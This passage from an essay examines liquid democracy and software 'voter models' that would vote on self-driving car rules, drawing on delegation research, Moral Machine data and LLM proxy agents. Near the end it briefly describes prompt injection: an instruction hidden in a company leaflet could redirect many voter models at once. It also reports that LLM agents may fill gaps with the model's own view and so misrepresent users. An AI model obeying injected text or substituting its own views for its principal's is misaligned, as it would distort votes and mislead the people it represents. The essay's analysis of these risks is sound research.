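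*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) includes delegation by topic, passing votes on and instant recall among the six components of liquid democracy. Instant recall needs some care with cars, because if the rules followed every change of delegate, the space cars leave cyclists might change from one day to the next. The city could let residents change delegates at any time but count the votes only once a year. Green-Armytage's similar safeguard lets the legislature delay a change of policy to leave time for public discussion.

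### Why a delegate might vote better than you

Green-Armytage argues that direct and representative democracy both have trouble with information. In a direct democracy, citizens who learned about every issue would have time for little else. If they voted without learning about the issues, the results would be partly random and easy for a publicity campaign to sway. Electing representatives saves this effort, but voters may find it hard to tell which candidates share their values. They also get the same representative for every issue, and Carla may agree with her councillor about schools but not about cyclists.

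He measures the benefit of delegation by what he calls expressive loss, the squared distance between the vote a person casts and the vote she would cast if she were fully informed. Suppose voters choose how heavily cars should weigh a pedestrian's risk relative to a passenger's, where 1 means equally. If Carla were fully informed, she would choose 1.5. But she finds the scale confusing and typically misses by 0.5 in either direction, so her expected loss is 0.5² = 0.25.

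Elena seems to favor 1.3. Carla may have misjudged Elena's view by about 0.3, and Elena may miss her own target by about 0.1. If these errors are independent and don't lean in either direction, Carla's expected loss from delegating is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.14. Carla does better by delegating, even though Elena disagrees with her and she doesn't know Elena's views well.

Green-Armytage extends the argument to chains of delegation. If Elena passes her votes on only when this brings the result closer to her own view, Carla should benefit on average too. This is less convincing if the errors lean the same way. If people at each step choose someone a little better informed, and better-informed people tend to care a little more about short trips, Carla's vote could be far from what she wanted after three steps. Green-Armytage accepts that shared errors are a danger, for instance when a group of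 delegates misleads many voters about its values.

### Nine citizens and three voters

In *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) model a vote in which only a few people take part and everyone else gives their vote to the active voter whose opinion is closest to their own. They compare the result with what the whole population would have chosen.

Suppose nine citizens want cars to weigh a pedestrian's risk, relative to a passenger's, at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0. The city uses the median, the middle answer when the votes are sorted. If everyone votes, the result is 1.1. But the people who care most about pedestrians may be the most likely to vote. Suppose only three people do: one of the two at 1.0, and the people at 1.9 and 2.0.

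| Who votes | Votes cast at each weight | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All nine citizens | One for each citizen | 1.1 |
| Three citizens, without delegation | One at 1.0, one at 1.9, one at 2.0 | 1.9 |
| The same three, with delegation | Six at 1.0, two at 1.9, one at 2.0 | 1.0 |

With delegation, the citizen at 1.5 chooses the voter at 1.9, who is slightly closer than the one at 1.0. The other five non-voters choose the voter at 1.0. The result is 0.1 away from what the nine citizens would have chosen together, instead of 0.8.

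Cohensius and colleagues prove that delegation never makes the median less accurate in their model. The middle citizen, at 1.1, gives her vote to the nearest active voter. Everyone below her chooses that voter or a lower one, and everyone above her chooses that voter or a higher one, so at least half the votes are at or below that voter's position and at least half are at or above it. The weighted median is therefore the active voter closest to the middle citizen. Without delegation, the median is also an active voter, but may be one further from her.

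When opinions are spread evenly around the middle and there are enough active voters, doubling their number cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter with delegation, but only to about half without it.

Delegation would usually also help a city that used the average instead of the median. In the example, the average is 1.27 for all nine citizens, 1.63 for the three voters alone, and 1.31 with delegation. But if opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the three active voters are at 0.25, 0.25 and 1, their plain average is exactly right at 0.5, and delegation moves it to about 0.53.

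The researchers suggest that weighting members' votes by their number of followers could also improve assemblies of randomly selected citizens. This would help with the earlier objection that under Farmer's proposal a hundred people would decide for everyone else. After the assembly spent several weekends questioning engineers, each resident could give their vote to the member they most agreed with, or vote directly.

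This assumes that people can find the delegate closest to them and that delegates vote as expected. Suppose the citizen at 1.9 campaigns as a moderate who favors 1.15. The citizens at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 now think she is the closest of the three, so she holds four votes, including her own. The voter at 1.0 also has four, and the voter at 2.0 has one. If she then votes for 1.9, the median is 1.9, and delegation has not improved the result for the city.

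The model is also less favorable to delegation when people choose one delegate for a long list of yes-or-no questions. If the list is long enough, almost everyone who usually sides with the majority chooses the same active voter, the one who agrees with the majority most often. Cohensius and colleagues call this a "dictatorship of the best expert". They found much less concentration of power in real data on French voters, sushi preferences and course choices. More representative voters attracted more followers, but power was spread among several of them, and delegation improved the results except in the French data when very few voters were active. Naming a different delegate for each topic should reduce the concentration further.

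### One expert or 101 voters

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, ask whether delegation helps people find a right answer, rather than whether it reflects what they want. In the earlier jury theorem example, 101 independent voters each had a 60% chance of being right, and their majority was right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, every voter has chosen someone better informed, but the group's accuracy falls to 80%.

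The next table spreads the 101 votes as evenly as possible among several experts, each of whom is independently right 80% of the time.

| Who casts the votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 101 ordinary voters | About 98% |
| 1 expert | 80% |
| 5 experts | About 94% |
| 9 experts | About 98% |
| 21 experts | About 99.9% |

Even five experts do worse than the crowd they replace, because three mistaken experts are enough to decide the vote. A group of 21 experts is better informed than the crowd and has enough independent opinions for mistakes to cancel out.

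Kahng and colleagues prove that voters can't reliably avoid the bad cases on their own. If each voter relies only on what she knows about the people around her, no method of delegating can beat direct voting by a definite margin in some large groups without doing noticeably worse in others. This holds even though the model assumes that people delegate only to someone better informed.

A voter who knows one better-informed person can't tell how many others are about to choose the same person. Delegating would help if everyone knew a different expert and would be a mistake if everyone knew the same one, but each voter's own situation could look the same in both cases.

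A central authority can see how many votes each person holds. Kahng and colleagues design an algorithm that uses this information to assign votes to better-informed people while limiting how many anyone can hold. They prove that it passes both tests, as long as no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong. The limit can rise with the number of voters, but only very slowly.

This impossibility result is about the worst case, which real voters may not encounter often. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Berinsky and colleagues found that liquid democracy meets probabilistic versions of both tests under several more realistic models of how people delegate. But in the two experiments in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022), groups that could delegate did worse than groups in which everybody voted. Participants in the first experiment knew how likely they and the experts were to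 be right, while participants in the second, a perceptual task, did not. In the first experiment, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have, so a city would be unwise to make delegation the default.

All these results assume that the question has a right answer, and a question about cyclists' safety and delay may not have one. If it doesn't, a standard argument for liquid democracy no longer applies either. As *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) explains, the political theorists Blum and Zuber defend delegation partly on the grounds that better-informed people make better decisions when there is an objectively correct answer.

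But Green-Armytage's argument still holds, because it compares Carla's vote with what she would want if she were fully informed. Relying on one expert is also still risky. If Elena misreads the injury statistics or misunderstands what her followers care about, the mistake affects every vote she holds.

### The Pirate Party's professor

The German Pirate Party used liquid democracy on a large scale, through the online platform LiquidFeedback. Kahng and colleagues cite a report in *Der Spiegel* about a member, a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg, who had collected so many votes that his own was "like a decree". They also cite a 2015 study of the party's voting data by Kling and colleagues, who found that the most powerful delegates voted reasonably and did not abuse their position.

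That finding is less reassuring for a vote on cars than it is for the Pirates. A robotaxi company could gain a lot from a slightly shorter waiting time behind cyclists, and it would be easier to win over one delegate with 30,000 votes than 30,000 residents. In the example of the nine citizens, the voter at 1.0 holds six of the nine votes. If she changed her mind, or somebody paid her to, she could set the weight at any number. Her followers could take their votes back, but only if they noticed in time.

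Delegates who already have support may also attract more of it. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates delegation using ballots that people in the Swiss town of Aarau had cast directly. In one version, voters can see which delegates already have support and are more likely to choose them. According to the paper, nobody has measured how strong this effect is in real delegation networks. Better information wouldn't necessarily keep votes from concentrating. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) considers voters who can see how competent everyone else is and keep searching until they find nobody better. If one person is the most competent, that person ends up with all the votes.

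The city could cap the number of votes a delegate may hold, but then it would have to turn Carla away because other people had chosen Elena first. A gentler option is to let voters name several acceptable delegates and have a central algorithm choose among them to limit the largest vote totals. In a 2018 study that Kahng and colleagues describe, this greatly reduced the power of the biggest delegate.

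Green-Armytage's solution is a "virtual committee". Carla might choose a cycling instructor, a bus driver and Elena, and her vote would follow the result of a vote among the three. This reduces the power of any one delegate and makes Carla's vote more reliable. In Green-Armytage's example, where a voter trusts all the members equally but is unsure of their views, a committee of three has an expected loss 40% lower than a single delegate. The virtual committee seems the best of these options because it lets voters choose anyone they trust.

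Delegation also makes it harder to keep votes secret. A secret ballot protects Carla from an employer who might threaten her or a company that might pay her, because neither can check how she voted. But if Elena's vote is secret, Carla can't check it either, and the false moderate at 1.9 would go undetected. LiquidFeedback used open voting so that members could verify the results themselves, even though the party using it campaigned for privacy.

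Green-Armytage would keep the followers' votes secret but not the delegates'. Anyone willing to act as a delegate would publish their choices before voting day. Carla could then look up Elena's choices at the polling station and copy them onto her own anonymous ballot. Elena wouldn't know that Carla had copied her, and Carla would see exactly what she was voting for. Dev could also copy Elena's choices, but he would have to publish his own ballot if he wanted others to copy it.

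Carla can't change her vote after the election, however, because nobody can tell which ballot is hers. That matters little if the city votes on the rules once a year. Copying also makes a cap harder to enforce. The voting machines could count how many people had copied Elena without recording who they were, but they would have to refuse the next person once she reached the limit.

### Loops and contradictions

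If Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Ana, no one casts their three votes. Most platforms treat such votes as void, according to *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022). This would be harsh, because the three may not know about each other's choices. The city could warn them before the deadline, or let each name a backup delegate. Green-Armytage's copying scheme mostly avoids the problem, because Carla can copy only choices that someone has already published.

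An earlier paper, also called *Liquid Democracy* (2016), studies loops along with a less obvious problem. A voter who uses different delegates for related questions can end up with votes that contradict each other. Suppose Carla names a cyclist, a driving instructor and a commuter as her delegates on three questions:

- The cyclist votes that cars must leave at least 1.5 meters when passing a bicycle.
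- The driving instructor votes that cars must never cross the center line to pass one.
- The commuter votes that cars must never wait behind one for more than ten seconds.

Each of these rules is reasonable on its own, but on a narrow road a car can't follow all three. People who vote directly can also contradict themselves, but they have a chance to notice, whereas none of Carla's delegates sees her whole ballot. The city should therefore treat passing a cyclist as a single topic and offer complete policies, each covering how much room to leave, when to cross the line and how long to wait.

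### Who should be allowed to collect votes

Green-Armytage would let people delegate their votes to political parties and non-profit organizations as well as to individuals. For self-driving cars, the obvious candidates include philosophers, road-safety groups and carmakers.

There is little reason to exclude philosophers, but the research by Schwitzgebel and Cushman offers no reason to give them extra votes. A resident persuaded by a philosopher's argument about risk can follow it. A philosopher would still need help with the facts, such as how many injuries a slower approach to crosswalks would prevent.

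Road-safety groups know these facts, and voters can easily tell what they stand for, but the groups may give too little weight to anything besides safety. A group that exists to prevent injuries has no reason to care whether a nurse gets home ten minutes later, and its supporters might not share its priorities once they saw the effect on their own trips. To address this, the city could show the expected delays and injuries next to each delegate's published vote.

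Carmakers and robotaxi companies are the hardest case because they have relevant expertise and some customers may trust them, but they also have a financial interest in the result and can contact thousands of passengers directly. A company could add a "Let us vote for you" button to its app, switch it on by default for new customers, and offer a free ride to anyone who leaves it on. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2024) warns that liquid democracy is vulnerable to outside influence of this general kind, and people's habit of delegating too often would increase that vulnerability.

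A ban on company delegates would be hard to enforce. If voters copy published ballots, a company that collects votes is almost the same as one that recommends how to vote, and few cities would want to ban recommendations. A company could also pay a friendly road-safety group to collect votes for it. Regulating how delegates get their votes would probably be more effective. The city could require people to choose a delegate through its own website or at the polling station, prohibit rewards for doing so, and make delegates disclose who funds them. It could also make every delegation expire after a year, so that no delegate kept votes only because people had forgotten about them.

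Delegates need money because studying the options takes time. Green-Armytage proposes a public fund in which each voter directs an equal share to a person of their choice, with limits on salaries and audits of spending. The amounts could be small for a vote on cars, but they might let Elena study the question for a month without taking money from a company that wants a particular answer.

Paid delegates could also be required to explain their positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) objects that liquid democracy settles who decides but not how they deliberate. Delegates could collect thousands of votes without answering a critic. Green-Armytage wants influential delegates to take part in public debates, and suggests reducing their pay if they refuse. If the city did this, a carmaker's delegate would have to defend a shorter waiting time in front of people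 who cycle to work.

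## Letting a software model vote for each person

A delegate like Elena can study road safety for a month, but when a child runs into the road, the car has a fraction of a second to choose a path, which is too little time to ask her. Cars will also encounter situations that no ballot listed. Some computer scientists therefore propose virtual democracy, in which a software model of each person, trained on their earlier answers, votes in their place.

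Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for cars from 18.3 million answers that 1.3 million people had given on the Moral Machine. Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect answers.** Voters compare pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs each.
2. **Learn.** The software uses each person's answers to build a model of that person's preferences.
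3. **Summarize.** It combines the individual models into a single model of the whole group.
4. **Decide.** When a car faces a dilemma, it uses the group model and a voting rule to pick one of the available options.

The fourth step applies only if the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

The lack of time in an emergency is a weaker argument for voter models than it seems. The car uses a summary that the software computed beforehand, because an election among 1.3 million models would take too long. A city could just as well hold a direct vote on driving rules and install the result in advance.

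A better argument for voter models is the variety of driving situations. A ballot can include a question about passing a cyclist on a straight road in daylight, but it can't cover every combination of speed, rain, road width and oncoming traffic. Ten such features with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. A voter model can also turn a person's judgments about cases into numbers such as w₂, the weight on inequality.

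### A formula for one voter

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome of a dilemma with 23 numbers, called features. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as men, pregnant women and dogs. The other three record whether the characters are inside the car, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total.

The model gives each voter a weight for every feature and predicts the voter's choice between two outcomes with this formula:

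P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

- **x and z** are the two outcomes, each written as a list of features.
- **β** (beta) is the voter's list of weights, one for each feature.
- **The dot** means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. β·x is the utility of x, or how good the voter considers that outcome, and β·(x − z) is how much better x is than z.
- **Φ** (phi) turns this difference into a probability. It is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

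The model is linear, so each extra unit of a feature changes the utility by the same amount. For example, saving a fifth person adds as much utility as saving a second.

The model uses Φ because people don't always give the same answer. It assumes that a voter's feeling about each outcome varies randomly around its utility, following a bell curve. This random variation often changes the choice when x and z have similar utilities, but almost never does when x has a much higher utility.

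### Three voters and one dilemma

Suppose a car can spare either three passengers (option x) or two pedestrians (option z). For simplicity, each option has only two features: the number of people spared, and a 1 if they are pedestrians or a 0 if they are not. Option x is then (3, 0) and option z is (2, 1), so x − z is (1, −1).

| Voter | Weights (β) | Utility of x | Utility of z | Difference | Chance of choosing x |
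|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 62% |
| Carla | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 24% |
| Ben | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 54% |

Ana cares mostly about numbers, and Carla cares mostly about protecting pedestrians. Ben is close to indifferent.

If each model voted for the option its voter is more likely to choose, x would win two votes to one. But if the three people voted themselves, and their random variations were independent, x would have only a 45% chance of winning, because Carla is fairly sure to vote for z, while Ana and Ben could easily go either way. Treating each prediction as a definite vote discards this information, so a voter model's output should include its level of confidence.

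The same formula works for ordinary driving if the features describe risk. In the earlier cyclist example, passing close had an average risk of 2.67 and an average gap of 3.33, while passing wide had an average risk of 3.33 and an average gap of 1.33. Suppose a voter's weights are −1 for average risk and −0.5 for inequality, as measured by the average gap. These are her values of w₁ and w₂ with the signs reversed, because she wants less of both. Passing close then has a utility of −4.33 and passing wide −4.00. The difference is −0.33, so the model gives her a 37% chance of choosing the close pass.

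### Finding the weights

Nobody knows their own β, so the software estimates it from their choices. It uses maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

Suppose Dev has made two comparisons. He spared two pedestrians rather than three passengers, and then four passengers rather than one pedestrian. Here is how three possible sets of weights would explain his answers:

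| Possible weights for Dev | Chance of his first answer | Chance of his second answer | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 38% | 90% | 35% |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 76% | 38% | 29% |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 66% | 73% | 48% |

The third set fits best, since Dev seems to care about both pedestrians and numbers. The software searches through all possible weights, not just three, for the β that makes this sum as large as possible:

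log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + log Φ(β·(X₂ − Z₂)) + … + log Φ(β·(Xₙ − Zₙ))

X₁ is the outcome the voter chose in the first comparison, Z₁ is the one they rejected, and n is the number of comparisons. Adding logarithms gives the same best-fitting weights as multiplying the probabilities and is easier for a computer. The sum also has no false peaks, so the software can find the best weights by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the fit. This makes it practical to fit models for more than a million people.

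Two answers are too few to determine Dev's weights, because many other combinations explain them at least as well. The Moral Machine data have the same problem, since users gave about 14 answers each and the model has 23 weights. Many quite different sets of weights will usually fit all 14 answers perfectly but predict different answers to the next dilemma.

### How many answers a model needs

Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters whose true weights they knew to find out how quickly the models improve. They compared the group's choice among five options under the true weights with its choice under the weights the software learned. The next table shows how often the two choices matched.

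| Number of features | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of features made the task considerably harder, so 14 answers seem very few for a model with 23 features. Doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the match to 89.3% with 10 features and 30 comparisons. Some of the individual models' mistakes presumably canceled out, so a group's result can be more accurate than the models behind it.

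These figures are optimistic because the simulated voters followed the formula exactly, so the test can't show whether real people think in weighted sums. The researchers couldn't repeat the test with the Moral Machine's users because nobody knows what all 1.3 million of them would have chosen in a new dilemma.

When each person has given only a few answers, the software can use other people's answers to improve its model of that person. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assume that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, are spread around a common average. The software estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights at the same time. It also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high value on babies usually put a high value on pregnant women too, it can estimate someone's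 view of one from their view of the other.

They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and tested it on the remaining five. Its predictions improved steadily as they added more people, up to 128. When they fitted each person's model separately, adding people made no difference.

Borrowing from other people's answers makes unusual voters look more ordinary than they are. Suppose the average weight on pedestrians is 0.3 and most people are close to it, but Carla's eight answers point to 0.9. The software might estimate 0.45, because such odd answers are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of a very unusual person. In the dilemma above, her chance of choosing the passengers would rise from 24% to 40%. With ten times as many answers, the estimate might be 0.76. Borrowing improves the predictions on average, but until Carla has answered a lot of questions, her predicted vote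 will partly reflect other people's answers.

### Letting models allocate food

The best-known practical test of voter models involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Its staff had to choose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the poorest neighborhoods can end up with less food.

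For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping people involved in the service build models that would vote on these choices. They began with 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, and 15 completed all the individual sessions. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation, and the software learned a model from the answers.

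Participants could also write their own model by giving each factor a score. The researchers then showed them both models as graphs, along with sample decisions, and asked which one represented them better. According to *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021), participants chose after seeing how both models had handled 50 test comparisons.

Many participants answered up to 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that models built from these answers predicted the participants' choices about 90% of the time. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients, and the software combined the rankings into a recommendation for the staff. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without transporting it any farther.

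An accuracy of 90% is encouraging, but it can hide poor results on close questions. Suppose 80 out of 100 comparisons are easy and the model gets 98% of them right, while the other 20 are close and it gets only 58% right. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, although it does little better than a coin toss on the questions that divide people. No model can match every answer, though, when people change their own answers to hard questions from week to week. A fair test would report the close cases separately and compare the model's accuracy with the voter's own consistency.

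A city would also struggle to reproduce the conditions. The participants knew the service well and spent hours on their models, and a staff member could reject a bad recommendation. Even so, the people who eat the food had no models. Staff at the recipient organizations represented them, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for these clients. A vote on self-driving cars could easily leave out pedestrians in the same way if the organizer recruited people through a robotaxi app.

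### Moral judgments that don't add up

Linear weights may misdescribe how people think about moral questions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a donated kidney, and asked them to explain their choices between pairs of patients. Some gave patients points, much as the formula does, but half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't reproduce.

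One person thought it mattered whether a patient had children or other dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when the danger of staying on dialysis becomes serious. For others, the importance of one fact depended on another. For example, dependents might matter only if they were young.

Views about driving could easily have the same structure. Suppose Ana doesn't mind delays of up to a minute but hates longer ones. A linear model has to give every second of delay the same weight, so it will overestimate how much she minds a 20-second wait behind a cyclist, underestimate how much she minds a three-minute one, or both. It also can't represent the view that passing distance matters more at 80 km/h than at 20 km/h, unless someone adds a feature that combines distance and speed.

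Engineers can add a feature such as "seconds of delay beyond the first minute", which lets a weighted sum describe Ana perfectly. But they first have to know her threshold, Ben's may be at two minutes, and every added feature means asking each voter more questions.

How a voter model reaches the right prediction probably doesn't matter in familiar cases, because a rule and a weighted sum will often favor the same option. They are most likely to disagree in unusual cases, which are the main reason for having a voter model.

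The interviews are limited too, because each person judged only three pairs of patients and people's explanations may not describe how they decided. But the interviews brought out details that would not appear in a list of choices. Four of the 20 people changed their minds about what was relevant while explaining themselves. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then began using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of some answers, and some of them wanted more information.

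Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weights with explicit rules and adding short interviews to surveys. A neural network could learn thresholds by itself, but voters would find it much harder to check because it has no list of weights that they could read and challenge individually.

### Voter models built on language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can conduct interviews themselves. A voter could tell one "I don't mind waiting a minute, but not three" without anyone having to turn this into a feature first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, describes a possible voter model that would learn a citizen's views from past votes and conversations, vote when the answer was clear, and consult the citizen when it wasn't. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, and people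 who rarely vote could have as much influence as those who always do.

The evidence so far is less impressive. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers picked the proposal they preferred from pairs drawn from the two main candidates' programs. The data covered 267 people, who made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals.

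Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the other half from basic facts alone, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. They were usually more accurate than assuming that people always pick proposals from the candidate on their own side.

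The experiments date from 2024, and current language models would probably do better. But even a better model would make the same predictions for two people with the same age, sex, education, home town and politics, because it has no other information about them. If 70% of the people who fit a description want cars to leave cyclists plenty of room when passing, a model given only that description can be right about at most 70% of them, and improving on that would require asking them.

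The models were also more accurate for some people than for others. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. Unequal accuracy can change who wins a vote, even if the errors don't favor either side. Suppose 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates vote on whether cars must pass cyclists widely:

| | Really want wide passing | Accuracy of their models | Model votes for wide passing |
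|---|---|---|---|
| 100 graduates | 40 | 80% | 44 |
| 100 non-graduates | 70 | 60% | 54 |
| Total | 110 | | 98 |

Wide passing loses because only 49% of the models vote for it, although 55% of the voters support it. Model errors pull each group's result toward an even split, most strongly in the group with the worst models, so the non-graduates' clear preference nearly disappears. If the models had been 80% accurate for everyone, wide passing would have won with 106 votes. The figures are invented, but a city should check the accuracy for each group and not only the average.

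The order of the options could also change the predictions. When Gudiño-Rosero swapped the two proposals, some models gave a consistent answer less than 70% of the time. The thesis concludes that language models aren't ready for a full system of this kind.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where an AI agent interviews its user about their views and keeps notes on what it learns. The agent can then join online debates without the user, write an opinion on the user's behalf, and rank proposed statements of what the group thinks. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions.

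Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical in content, the average similarity was 0.745 without a new interview and 0.649 with one. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same phrase, although almost all of them had substantial notes about their users. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

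Low and colleagues suspect that the language model filled gaps with its own usual view of the topic. They had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. But if they're right, this is a serious problem for a vote. Carla's and Ana's models might agree because both use the same commercial language model. A million voter models could then amount to one voter with a million ballots, and their shared mistakes wouldn't cancel out.

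Whoever controlled the software would have a lot of influence. AI Frontiers lists hacking and bias toward the company that built the model among the main dangers. A carmaker, for example, shouldn't supply the voter models that help set the rules for its own cars.

Outsiders could interfere as well. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text so that a language model treats part of it as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-assisted debates and studied how their success depended on the balance of opinion and the style of the message. A robotaxi company's leaflet can only try to persuade human readers, but an instruction in it might redirect thousands of voter models at once. One good reason to prefer a fixed list of weights is that it doesn't process text, so prompt injection can't affect it.

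### A prediction is not a vote

Even if a pollster could predict every ballot in a city correctly, the city couldn't cancel the election and swear in the predicted winner. Voters would lose the chance to reconsider or to vote differently than expected, and nobody would have asked them for their decision.

This objection is harder to meet than any complaint about accuracy, because better software can't resolve it. The case for a public vote is that it gives people with different values an equal say, and Carla doesn't get a say just because the city has predicted her answer.

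The Moral Machine's users didn't agree to vote. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that the website was originally created to understand how people make these decisions, and that their project began when they realized the same data could be used to automate the decisions. Someone who judged 13 dilemmas out of curiosity in 2016 had no reason to think a car might one day act on the answers.

An organizer could fix this by asking permission. If Carla may give her vote to Elena, it's hard to see why she may not give it to a voter model she has tested and trusts more. Like the model, Elena might vote in ways Carla wouldn't, and Carla accepts that risk when she delegates. A model she has chosen and can inspect and switch off seems to have much the same authority as a human delegate.

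A voter model still differs from Elena because nobody can hold it responsible for its vote. She can explain her reasons at a public meeting, and her followers can blame her if she was careless. With a model, the city would have to hold the organization that runs it responsible for its mistakes.

Permission also doesn't help with people who never respond. If they are left out, the active minority decides for everyone, which is a reason to model them from their age, education and neighborhood. Such models can estimate opinion well. In the Brazilian data, the choices of a random 5% of participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. When Gudiño-Rosero added predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, this rose to about 75%.

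But a city should treat such predictions like opinion polls and not count them as votes. It can use them to find out whether its voters are unrepresentative, and then try harder to reach the people who are missing. If it counted them as votes, the vote cast for Carla would depend on what other women of her age and education think, and could help defeat the option she prefers.

### Checking and retraining

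People who authorize a voter model need some way to control it, and the food project offers a good example. Participants could see how their two models worked, choose between them, and retrain the software with new answers if their views changed. For cars, the city could show Carla sample decisions in plain language, such as "Your model would let a car pass a cyclist at 1 meter to save 20 seconds."

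Carla should also be able to overrule her model. When the city votes on driving rules, the model could fill in a draft ballot, and she could have two weeks to change it. She could not overrule it in an emergency, because the car would act before she heard about it. For crash dilemmas, she would therefore have to approve or correct how her model handles a range of examples beforehand.

*Habermolt* shows how little people may use such controls. Its users can edit or withdraw anything their agents write, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. It seems more likely that most of the others didn't look than that they were satisfied. Because silence may not mean approval, a city should count a voter model's ballot only if the voter has confirmed it. Confirming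 would take a few minutes, which is much less work than studying the whole question.

A voter model also preserves opinions that its owner may have abandoned. Carla's model might learn in 2026 that she wants cars to wait behind cyclists. By 2030 she may have a long commute by robotaxi, or a child who cycles to school, but the model will still vote according to her 2026 views. Self-driving cars are new enough that many people's views of them will probably change with experience.

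Retraining can deal with this if the voter notices the problem. Low and colleagues recommend asking users who correct an agent whether it misrepresented them or they have changed their minds. If Carla has changed her mind, her earlier votes should stand because they reflected her view at the time, but if the model misrepresented her from the start, the city may need to correct the earlier count. *Habermolt* can't distinguish these cases, and correcting an agent's notes doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted.

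AI Frontiers raises a deeper worry, that people might spend less time discussing and defending their political views, which is partly how they form them. We might not mind forgetting how to drive once cars drive themselves, but forgetting how to govern ourselves would be much worse. Hearing a cyclist at a public meeting describe being hit by a car door might change Carla's mind, but it can't change a voter model's predictions. Carla will only hear the cyclist if she still goes to meetings, and she has less reason to go if software votes for her. She might also start to accept the model's predictions as her opinions instead of working out her own.

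An expiry date would reduce this danger. Each year, the city could switch off every voter model until its owner had answered 20 new questions. Some should be cases where the model's prediction is close to even, like Ben's 54%, because those answers improve the model most. Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas where their model was less certain, which suggests that people find these cases hard too. The rest should be chosen at random, since the model can also be wrong when it gives one choice a high probability.

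Comparing the random answers with the model's predictions would give Carla only a rough idea of whether to trust it. Even if the model got 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The city could show her the questions it got wrong and let her decide whether the mistakes matter. If they do, she could retrain the model, vote herself or give her vote to Elena.

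## Combining the votes into one decision

Ana, Carla and Ben now have voter models, but the models disagree about the dilemma from the last section, in which a car can spare either three passengers or two pedestrians. Ana's and Ben's models lean toward the passengers, with probabilities of 62% and 54%, while Carla's gives the passengers only 24%. The outcome depends on how the organizer combines the three:

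| Method | Passengers | Pedestrians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each model one vote for its likelier choice | 2 votes | 1 vote | Passengers |
| Add up the models' probabilities | 1.40 votes | 1.60 votes | Pedestrians |
| Average the weights, then score the options | 1.10 points | 1.20 points | Pedestrians |

In the last row, the average weights are about 0.367 for each person spared and 0.467 for sparing pedestrians. Three passengers therefore score 3 × 0.367 = 1.10, and two pedestrians score 2 × 0.367 + 0.467 = 1.20.

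### Counting voters or weighing preferences

Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, which a majority count ignores. Carla prefers sparing the pedestrians by 0.7 points, while Ana and Ben together prefer sparing the passengers by only 0.4. Ben barely cares which option wins, so it seems odd for his vote to cancel Carla's.

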